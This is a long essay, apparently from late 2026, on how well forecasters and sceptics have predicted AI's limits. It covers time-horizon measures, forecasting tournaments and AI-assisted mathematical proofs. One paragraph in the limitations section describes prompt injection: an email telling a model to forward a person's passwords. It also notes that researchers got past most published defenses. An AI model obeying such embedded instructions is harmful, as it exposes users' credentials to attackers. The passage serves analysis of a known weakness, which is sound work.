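Kambhampati passes this test fairly well. In early 2024 he wrote that LLMs could not plan "by themselves", and he recommended combining them with programs that check their plans. His argument about a fixed amount of computation per token doesn't apply to a model that can write thousands of tokens before it answers. His group renamed o1 a "large reasoning model", but it also published o1's scores within weeks and reported how much they had improved. A reader of his work in early 2024 would still have underestimated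 how soon AI would plan well, because the improvement came from a new way of training the same kind of network.

The reply doesn't help Bender and Koller with arithmetic, because they defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and GPT-3 was such a system. They can use the reply for later chatbots, because they had allowed that other kinds of training data might supply some meaning, and developers now train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. The reply doesn't help LeCun much. He said that the information was missing from text, and a chain of thought doesn't add information about tables.

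Replying that a successful system isn't a "pure" LLM makes the original claim untestable if people decide what counts as pure only after they see what worked. Nearly every leading model now uses reinforcement learning and a chain of thought, so "pure LLMs can't plan" is a claim about systems that few people use. It gives an investor or a government no reason to expect that AI will fail at planning. The label is also disputed, since an OpenAI researcher described o1 as "just" an LLM trained with reinforcement learning.

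Supporters of AI have to be equally careful about what they credit to a model. The same GPT-6 Astra network scored 62.7% on the third ARC test when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with a setup that also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. OpenAI had found the same effect in July, as described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one of the games, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level after the first, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Anyone who had looked only at the leaderboard might have concluded that language models can't learn new games, when much of the problem was that the system didn't retain its earlier reasoning.

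### Limitations that remain in late 2026

Sceptics can point to several weaknesses that have persisted through many generations of models, the best known being hallucination. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), an August review of AI in science, still lists it among the main shortcomings, along with limited robustness and the difficulty of understanding how models reach their answers. The review doesn't measure how common hallucinations are. Their persistence supports Marcus and Davis's doubts about trust, but it doesn't show that the rate has stopped falling.

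There is a stronger case that vulnerability to malicious instructions is structural. If a model reads an email containing the instruction "forward this person's passwords to the following address", it may follow it, because the user's instructions and the text of the email reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart, which is how programmers stop similar attacks on databases. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never fully prevent such attacks. The tests and the warning are both a year old, and better training can still make these attacks succeed less often. A company can also limit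 the damage by not giving the model access to passwords. But the mixing of instructions and data gives forecasters a specific reason to expect the weakness to last, and most claims about limits don't offer one.

Reliability also remains uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for agents that help with its research. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. In September the company had announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains how it uses the term. These statements are compatible, since a system that sometimes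 finishes a three-day task can also fail at half of the three-hour ones. A claim that a system can or cannot do a task is therefore vague unless it includes a success rate.

Learning after deployment is harder to judge. A person who starts a new job gets better at it for months, but using a chatbot normally doesn't change its weights. The chatbot can reread notes and earlier conversations, and the ARC games show that this is enough to learn a small new world within one session. Some winning entries in the ARC contests also adapted to each puzzle while working on it. The games are too short to show whether notes can replace months of experience in an unusual company. So far, LEAP's experts have been right to give this limitation the highest number in their 2025 survey.

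AI is also much further behind in the physical world. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, but it still made frequent mistakes. Jedlička describes laboratories in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. This is easier than working in homes because people can arrange a laboratory to suit the robot. Software agents can practice millions of times at little expense, while a robot's mistakes can break real objects. That is a good reason to expect slower progress in robotics, but not to expect that progress will stop.

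### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure of how well AI handles long tasks. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is how long those people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that a program can check.

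The doubling time is more reliable than the number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow, which would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62.

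The same proportional increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is harder to achieve from some starting points than from others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to work out how a task's length relates to its difficulty for AI. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

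A success rate of 50% is also too low for most jobs. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would mean a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes. Real models don't fail at such a constant rate. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's guide to the measure, also warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. Agents did worse on messier tasks. They also did worse when they were scored on the quality of the whole result and not just on whether it passed automatic tests.

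*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to measure this gap. It compares extrapolations of METR's results with figures from inside OpenAI and Google on how long a task their models can complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam estimated many of the horizons from models' scores on other tests, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. Still, an error of a few percent in METR's method couldn't explain a gap that large. Anyone who takes "27 hours" to mean that an AI can replace an engineer for that long is expecting far too much.

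Models also lag in judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, the article reports. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. A sceptic can fairly say that long software tasks overstate what AI can do at work, but not that AI has stopped improving at those tasks or at ones that are hard to score.

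### Scoring a sceptical forecast from 2025

Most sceptics don't write down enough predictions to be scored. An exception is *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025), posted that March on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about AI. Ruthenis argues, without relying on a supposed expert consensus, that language models do well only on problems close to their training data and lose track of tasks that move far from anything familiar. Ruthenis expects apparent progress to continue without leading to AGI.

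| Prediction | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2025 | Too optimistic: the best models solved about 40% of its main set |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 will bring small improvements and "meaningless benchmark jumps" | Wrong, if the names count; the prediction was about much larger models |
| Reinforcement learning won't generalize far beyond tasks that are easy to check | Partly right: judgment lags, but is improving |
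| Models will fail reliably outside the environments they trained for | Mostly wrong: GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games |
| Reports of AI innovating by itself will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong for mathematics |
| The case for other views will evaporate by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Current methods will not produce AGI, and LLMs will still be tools in the 2030s | Open |

Ruthenis's forecast was most wrong about innovation. Ruthenis expected that longer chains of thought would not lead to mathematics being "solved", but added that if they did, the rest of the forecast might be invalid. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks of points and lines, and AI has since solved a Millennium Prize Problem. Many mathematical problems are still open, but AI is much closer to solving mathematics than Ruthenis expected.

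The post was more accurate about the difference between impressive results and dependable work. It predicted that agents would struggle with complex software and that models would be most useful as tools for people who know what they are doing. OpenAI's 75% failure rate on complex inference code fits that, as does its statement that people still set its research priorities. Other evidence conflicts with it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the speedup. If so, the tools are already changing the pace of AI research. But outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according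 to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Because the post gives almost no probabilities, nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. Someone who held each view at 60% would have scored much better than someone who was certain. Ruthenis admitted to "nagging doubts" and said in advance what would count against the forecast, which makes it more useful than most limit claims, including some that turned out to be more accurate. Its least careful prediction was that rival views would collapse within ten months.

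### Why the tally is not a probability

Of the eight claims in the first table, one has no test, and most of the others failed at least in part. The table is not enough evidence to put the next limit claim's chance of failing at 80%, even roughly.

One reason people overestimate how often limit claims fail is that failed claims are more likely to become famous. Suppose researchers make 1,000 limit claims and 300 of them fail within five years. If 10% of the failed claims become famous but only 1% of the others do, people will remember 30 claims that failed and 7 that held up. They would then estimate a failure rate of 81%, when the true rate is 30%.

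The eight claims are also not independent. Larger models and better training on instructions overturned four of them between 2020 and 2022, and reinforcement learning with long chains of thought overturned two more in late 2024. The eight claims therefore amount to roughly three separate events, which are weak evidence about the next one.

"Never" claims can be proved wrong but not right, so all the resolved ones will have failed, even if most of the open ones are true. Claims with deadlines can resolve either way. If Vitor's three-year bet had ended a few months earlier, before GPT-4o's image generator came out, he might well have won.

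Finally, the claims that have not been refuted differ from those that have. Researchers keep replacing the tests that models pass with harder ones, as Chollet has done twice. The remaining claims concern tasks such as operating robots in unfamiliar homes, making judgments that no program can check, and stopping attackers who adapt to every defense. Language models overcame the early obstacles mostly by learning from more text and from problems with checkable answers, and both are scarcer for these tasks. However, AI now does some of the research on overcoming the remaining obstacles, which it did not do in 2020. These differences push the estimate in opposite directions, and the tally doesn't show which matters more.

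## What misplaced certainty costs a forecast

A belief in a limit affects a forecast through some simple arithmetic. Let *L* be the probability that current methods face a binding limit, meaning one that keeps them from doing the task by the forecast's date. Let *F* be the chance of success by that date if there is no such limit. Let *G* be the chance of success if there is one, which would take a new method that gets round it. The forecast is then

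*p* = (1 − *L*)*F* + *LG*

Suppose, for illustration, that *F* is 60% and *G* is 5%. Someone who is 90% sure of the limit should give the event a 10.5% chance, while someone who is 50% sure should give it 32.5%. The table gives both forecasters' log scores in bits (base-2 logarithms), so a 50% forecast always receives a penalty of exactly 1 bit.

| Belief in the limit (*L*) | Forecast (*p*) | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
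|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.5% | 3.25 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 50% | 32.5% | 1.62 bits | 0.57 bits |

The 10.5% forecast scores 0.41 bits better than a 32.5% forecast if the event doesn't happen, and 1.63 bits worse if it does. Over many forecasts like this, being 90% sure of the limit rather than 50% sure improves the total score only if fewer than a fifth of the events happen. If the forecaster was 90% sure because of a proof they had heard about but never seen, and would otherwise have been 50% sure, they lowered their forecast by 22 percentage points because of a proof that may not exist.

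People who argue about AI's limits mostly argue about *L*, but *G* matters a lot when *L* is high. With *L* at 90%, raising *G* from 5% to 30% brings the forecast to 33%, about the same as cutting *L* to 50% would. Bar-Hillel was right that the translation methods of 1960 faced a limit, but he was wrong to set *G* at zero by writing that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning of "pen".

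A low forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster believes in a limit. Someone who sees no barrier but expects slow progress could set *L* to zero and *F* to 10%. Researchers need forecasters' reasons as well as their numbers to find out how limit claims affect forecasts.

### Four surprises for the forecasters of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. It brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four results that AI later achieved. The penalties below are calculated from those probabilities.

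| Result | Superforecasters | Penalty | Experts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 5.44 bits | 8.6% | 3.54 bits |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 3.43 bits | 21.4% | 2.22 bits |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 3.80 bits | 25% | 2.00 bits |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 2.31 bits | 43.5% | 1.20 bits |
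| Average | 9.7% | 3.74 bits | 24.6% | 2.24 bits |

Someone who had said 50% each time would have averaged 1 bit of log loss. If each result counts as a yes-or-no event, the average Brier scores are 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%.

But all four events happened, and a list like that favors anyone who predicts that everything will happen. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which covered much more than AI, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

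The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 600,000, but the actual amount was about 10,000. So they didn't underestimate technology in general. We can't tell from the probabilities alone whether they underestimated AI because they believed it had a limit or because they expected it to improve more slowly.

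### Could AI solve a Millennium Prize Problem?

LEAP's forecasts come closer to testing claims about AI's limits, because the panelists wrote down their reasons. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In its second survey, in August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve another or substantially help to solve it. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Experts disagreed widely; for 2030, a quarter of them said 50% or more and another quarter said 10% or less.

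Experts who gave low forecasts for AI in mathematics often argued that the current approach fundamentally could not succeed. One wrote that a "pattern matching paradigm doesn't extend to the deep creativity required". A specialist thought that AI could apply known techniques but that top mathematicians would find its new results very easy. Someone else argued more specifically that reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers can be scored, and that it wasn't clear how to supply these for mathematics beyond the level of human experts.

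Experts with high forecasts expected small improvements to language models to be enough when combined with human help and tools such as Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Many also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems. In June 2025, the president of the Clay Institute disagreed, saying people were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about any of them.

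OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems on September 8, 2026, less than a year after the survey closed. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can, even if the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth. This is one of the four statements that Clay's official description accepts as a solution, and the paper also proves a second. A group of about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

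On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it "working with Claude", according to the announcement, quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs the day after the announcement.

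The second success surprised people who already knew about the first. According to Williams, LEAP's superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, which earns a log-score penalty of 3.32 bits. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

### The fine print of the question

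LEAP's question may still resolve "No" for 2027. Under the rules given by Murphy and colleagues, it resolves "Yes" only if the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. In the second case, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that AI's part was original and important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI".

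Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write LEAP's report, explains his forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He says the Clay Institute considers a problem solved only after a solution appears in a suitable publication, at least two years pass and mathematicians generally accept it. A solution would therefore have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. Mayland gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2% comes almost entirely from the institute's rules, though it could be mistaken for extreme doubt about what AI can do.

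If Mayland reads the rules correctly, the 2027 question will resolve "No" and the median expert's 10% forecast will lose only 0.15 bits, even though AI solved the mathematics more than a year before the deadline. If an earlier statement by Clay is enough, the question will resolve "Yes" and the same forecast will lose 3.32 bits. The two-year wait leaves enough time for the 2030 question to resolve "Yes", and the median forecast of 20% would then lose 2.32 bits.

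The two proofs also fall under different parts of the rules. OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof themselves, so it needs no panel. Alpöge steered the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a rival 900-page draft without AI, which mathematicians are still reading. If that draft is correct, some of the five panelists might doubt that proving the hypothesis needed AI.

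### What the two proofs say about the forecasters

The two proofs contradict the claim that the current approach fundamentally cannot solve such a problem. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe the design of its internal model, so a sceptic could suppose it contains a new architecture. But the announcement does describe agents that exchange messages, run code and search a stored copy of the internet, which is close to what the optimists on the panel predicted.

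The sceptics argued that these problems need deep new ideas and that current AI cannot produce them. At least one of these premises must be false, but it isn't yet clear which. Tao said in March that the Riemann hypothesis was prized partly because a proof seemed to require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two existing areas. Williams writes that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains such ideas.

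The successes are weaker evidence about the forecasters' calibration. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise proves little. In the example with the formula, the event is about three times as likely under the 32.5% forecast as under the 10.5% forecast, so seeing it happen multiplies the odds in favor of the higher forecast by only about three.

The formula also shows why a sceptic may not change their mind much. Someone who was 90% sure of the limit before the event happened should still think there is a 43% chance that the limit was real and a new method got round it. Someone who was 50% sure should put that chance at 8%. So a sceptic who says that the successful system wasn't really a language model isn't necessarily making an excuse. But they should also raise their estimate of how easily developers get round limits, and use the higher value of *G*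 in the next forecast.

The median forecasts don't require any belief in a limit either. Mathematicians solved one Millennium problem in the 25 years before the survey. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution is about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI except that mathematicians would use it in every future solution could have nearly matched the median expert's forecasts for 2027 and 2030. Many of the experts with low forecasts mentioned this record. Mayland thought this rate was too high, since the problems are about a hundred years old on average.

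The state of the mathematics also mattered, so an expert who underestimated the chance of a solution may have been wrong about fluid mechanics rather than about AI. Before the proof, Scientific American reported that some people thought progress on Navier–Stokes was about to speed up sharply. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on related equations, built on a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started.

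The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus was more hopeful. In January 2025, it gave 58% to *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* A month earlier, it gave 40% to *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* Multiplying these gives 23%, more than twice the median LEAP expert's 10%, although the questions had different rules and the multiplication assumes that AI's share doesn't depend on the date. A very low forecast can be sensible when the deadline is a few months away, and the crowd was right to give only 0.8% to *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, which had a deadline of mid-2025.

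Finally, these surprises are not independent. The olympiad result, the MATH scores and both proofs all reflect how quickly AI learned to solve problems with checkable answers, so treating each one as a separate failure by forecasters would count the same mistake several times.

### Expecting a slowdown

In late 2025, LEAP's median expert also predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2's five was a smaller advance than the percentages suggest.

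In the survey of April and May 2026, experts expected AI's 80% time horizon on tasks to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in the same survey, the median forecast for when it would reach 8 hours was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

The two expert medians imply very different growth rates. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means doubling about every seven months, while going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 means doubling only about every three years. Medians of separate questions needn't form one consistent forecast, but these suggest that many experts expected a sharp slowdown soon after 2026. A model had reached an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours by May. If that horizon had then doubled every 3.6 months, the rate METR estimates for the 50% horizon, it would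 have passed 8 hours in October 2026. This is only an extrapolation, but anyone who expects growth to slow so much should be able to explain why.

A cautious, dated claim about what AI cannot do harms a forecast less than a certain one. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and that they might be the wrong tool because they seemed poor at producing new insights. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdraws that view because AI can now solve important open problems in mathematics and programs held five of the top ten places in a forecasting tournament that August. His words "still" and "might" allowed for this change. A reader who had given AI a 20% chance of catching up within a year would have lost 2.32 bits, a bad result that later forecasts can make up for.

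### Forecasts that were about right, or too high

Not everyone underestimates AI. At the start of 2025, a survey collected predictions from 421 people about where AI would be at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with the survey's organizers.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is the level of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
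| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

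The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-bench was too high. Cybench had the least accurate forecast of any of the tests. Epoch AI found that some forecasters hadn't extrapolated from earlier scores and had only remarked that the test was hard. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did. Many had correctly argued that models wouldn't invent truly new threats, but hadn't expected models to give novices meaningful help with existing ones. A model that can't do the hardest version of a task may still do enough of an easier version to be dangerous.

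Most of these forecasters had heard about the survey through an AI newsletter or social media, and half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were also forecasting only one year ahead, compared with three years for the olympiad question in the 2022 tournament. Their record therefore doesn't show that forecasters in general have become better calibrated. Within the group, people who expected such machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the 2022 tournament, too, accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to people's views about long-term risks. Someone can be good at predicting next year's test scores and wrong about AI in 2040, or the other way round.

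Optimists have been just as certain as sceptics. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of the five forecasts it has settled as missed, including Hinton's. The other three were that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only success was a prediction of gold at the mathematical olympiad. The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so this record is weak evidence of how optimists do on average.

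Hinton treated reading scans as the whole job in his forecast. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for mistakes, and hospitals need time and permission to change how they work. The formula for *p* leaves this out because it covers only whether AI can do a task. A forecaster predicting jobs has to multiply *p* by the chance that people will use AI for the task by then if it is able to do it. If there is a 90% chance that AI will be able to do a task, and a 30% chance that hospitals will adopt it in time if it can, the forecast should be 27%.

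Mayland made this adjustment for driverless taxis. He expected them to provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%. He didn't assume that cars cannot learn to drive. He compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because its abilities grow faster than companies can deploy them. Driverless taxi companies have to expand city by city and satisfy one regulator after another.

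### If AI does need a new paradigm

Many sceptics think that AGI will need something other than language models, and conclude that it must be far away. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts the premise for the sake of argument but disputes the conclusion. In terms of the formula, he grants a high *L* and argues that *G* is not small.

The argument uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. If *a* years have passed since the last breakthrough of a given size, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years for the next one is *a*/(*a* + *t*). Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017. The 25% and 50% columns below match the figures in the post, and the last column follows from the same formula.

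| Size of breakthrough needed | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| As big as deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Even someone who thinks AGI needs another breakthrough as big as deep learning should therefore give it a 25% chance of arriving within about five years. Alexander expects progress to be faster than the table suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and should matter even more once AI can contribute to the research.

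The weakest step is assuming that a breakthrough as important as the transformer would be enough for AGI. The next one might improve video generation and do nothing for AGI, or AGI might need three. If half of all breakthroughs of that size would be enough, the chance of a sufficient one within three years falls from 25% to about 12.5%.

The result also depends on which breakthroughs a person counts. Alexander's own list includes chains of thought, from 2024. If AGI needs only another step of that size, the median wait is two years, but if it needs an idea as basic as the neural network, which the list dates to the 1950s, the wait is about seventy. Alexander admits that the key question is how much of a new paradigm AI needs. Lindy's law doesn't answer it, and sceptics and optimists disagree about it as much as before.

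A past case shows how uncertain the rule is. Alexander's list has no breakthroughs between networks with several layers in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone applying the rule in 1976 would have put the median date of the next breakthrough at 1985, 25 years too early. The rule also gave a 21% chance of waiting at least until 2010, so the miss doesn't refute it. But the case shows that the long waits in the last column do happen.

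A new method also takes time to become useful. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander thinks the next delay will be much shorter, because most of that time went into building larger models and companies already have the computers. This is plausible if the new method runs well on the same chips and can be trained on the same data, but less plausible if it needs, for example, years of recordings from robots. Alexander also suggests that if progress stalls, companies will try the ideas they already have and make progress again within months. Widrow's group also had ideas and tried for years, without success, to train networks with several layers, though it had far less money and far fewer researchers than AI companies have now.

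Even with these objections, the argument still supports Alexander's main point. For the forecaster who is 90% sure of a limit, with *F* at 60%, raising *G* from 5% to Alexander's 25% raises the forecast from 10.5% to 28.5%, and even the more cautious 12.5% raises it to about 17%. Needing a new paradigm is a reason to expect a longer wait, but not to treat AGI in the next few years as practically impossible.

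### When a bad forecast changes a plan

A wrong probability does practical harm only if it changes someone's decision. Suppose a company can spend $1 million now to avoid losing $5 million if a particular AI system arrives. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of arrival is above 20%, so a manager who believes the 10.5% forecast will do nothing, while one who believes the 32.5% forecast will prepare. If 32.5% is right, doing nothing costs the company an extra $625,000 on average. If 10.5% is right, preparing wastes $475,000 on average.

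Both managers should prepare if it costs only $100,000, and neither should if it costs $2.5 million, so at those prices the dispute about the limit makes no difference to either plan. Cheap precautions are worth taking even for people who strongly doubt that AI will be able to do something. A forecast of 0% is much worse than one of 10%, because it makes every precaution look pointless, however cheap.

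The best-documented harms date from decades ago. For example, American funding for machine translation fell after 1966, and Britain lost confidence in AI after Lighthill's review. But the critics were largely right about the programs of their time, and nobody can say how much faster AI would have advanced with the lost funding.

For the 2020s, most of the evidence concerns points lost in forecasting tournaments, not money or lives. One can reasonably argue that governments that underestimate AI's help with biological weapons will be slow to guard against it, or that electricity companies that expected half the real growth in AI revenue will have built too little. Epoch AI's review documents both forecasting errors but doesn't trace either to a decision. It is also an argument, not a finding, that students who choose a career because AI "can't" do it may regret the choice.

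Too much confidence in AI could do just as much harm. Hinton's forecast about radiologists came with advice to stop training them, and a country that followed it in 2016 would have stopped training specialists it still needs. Training a radiologist takes about a decade from the start of medical school, so a country that noticed the mistake in 2021 would be short of them until around 2031.

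## Practices that make forecasts about AI's limits better calibrated

Researchers have run randomized experiments on three remedies for overconfidence: explaining a mechanism in writing, training in probabilistic reasoning, and forecasting in teams. Other advice, such as tracing a claim to its source, choosing indicators in advance, betting, and keeping wide error margins, rests mostly on argument. None of the experiments described below tested people's judgments about what AI cannot do.

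### Trace the claim

Someone who hears that "they've proved LLMs can't plan" can spend ten minutes looking for the proof. It helps to write down who made the claim, when, and about which system, and whether the source contains a theorem, an experiment or an opinion. If they can't find a source, the claim deserves about as much weight as a rumor.

Connor Desai and colleagues found that people discount repeated reports when they can see that the reports share a source. This is the closest experimental support for tracing claims to their origin, but the experiment measured confidence in a conclusion, not the accuracy of forecasts. Tracing can also fail if it stops short of the original paper. Someone who relied on a 2026 summary of Hahn's proof about parity would have missed that the proof assumes hard attention.

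### Explain the mechanism

The next step is to write out how the design leads to the failure. "It predicts the next token, so it can't plan" skips every step between the premise and the conclusion, and trying to fill them in should make that obvious.

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, tested whether such an exercise also changes opinions. In their first experiment, 198 Americans explained how two policies, such as a national flat tax, would work. Their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7. Among those who rated their positions both before and after explaining, the average distance from neutral fell from 1.41 to 1.28 on a scale from 0 to 3. In a second experiment, people who explained a policy became more moderate, but people who listed reasons for their position did not. In a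 third, among people with the strongest views, fewer donated a 20-cent bonus to a campaign group after explaining a policy than after listing reasons.

The effect on opinions has not held up. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) repeated the second experiment with 306 people and again with 405, and the third with 343. As before, explaining lowered people's ratings of their understanding, but their positions stayed just as extreme. *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong and found more extreme positions among those who had set out their understanding of a policy. *I Know That I Know Nothing* (Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo, 2018) reported an experiment with 296 people and found no sign that the exercise weakens the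 link between disagreeing with a group and being prejudiced against it.

Trying to explain something helps people notice that they don't understand it, but they may keep the same opinion anyway. A forecaster who can't fill in the steps of an explanation therefore has to change the probability deliberately.

### Which experts people turn to afterwards

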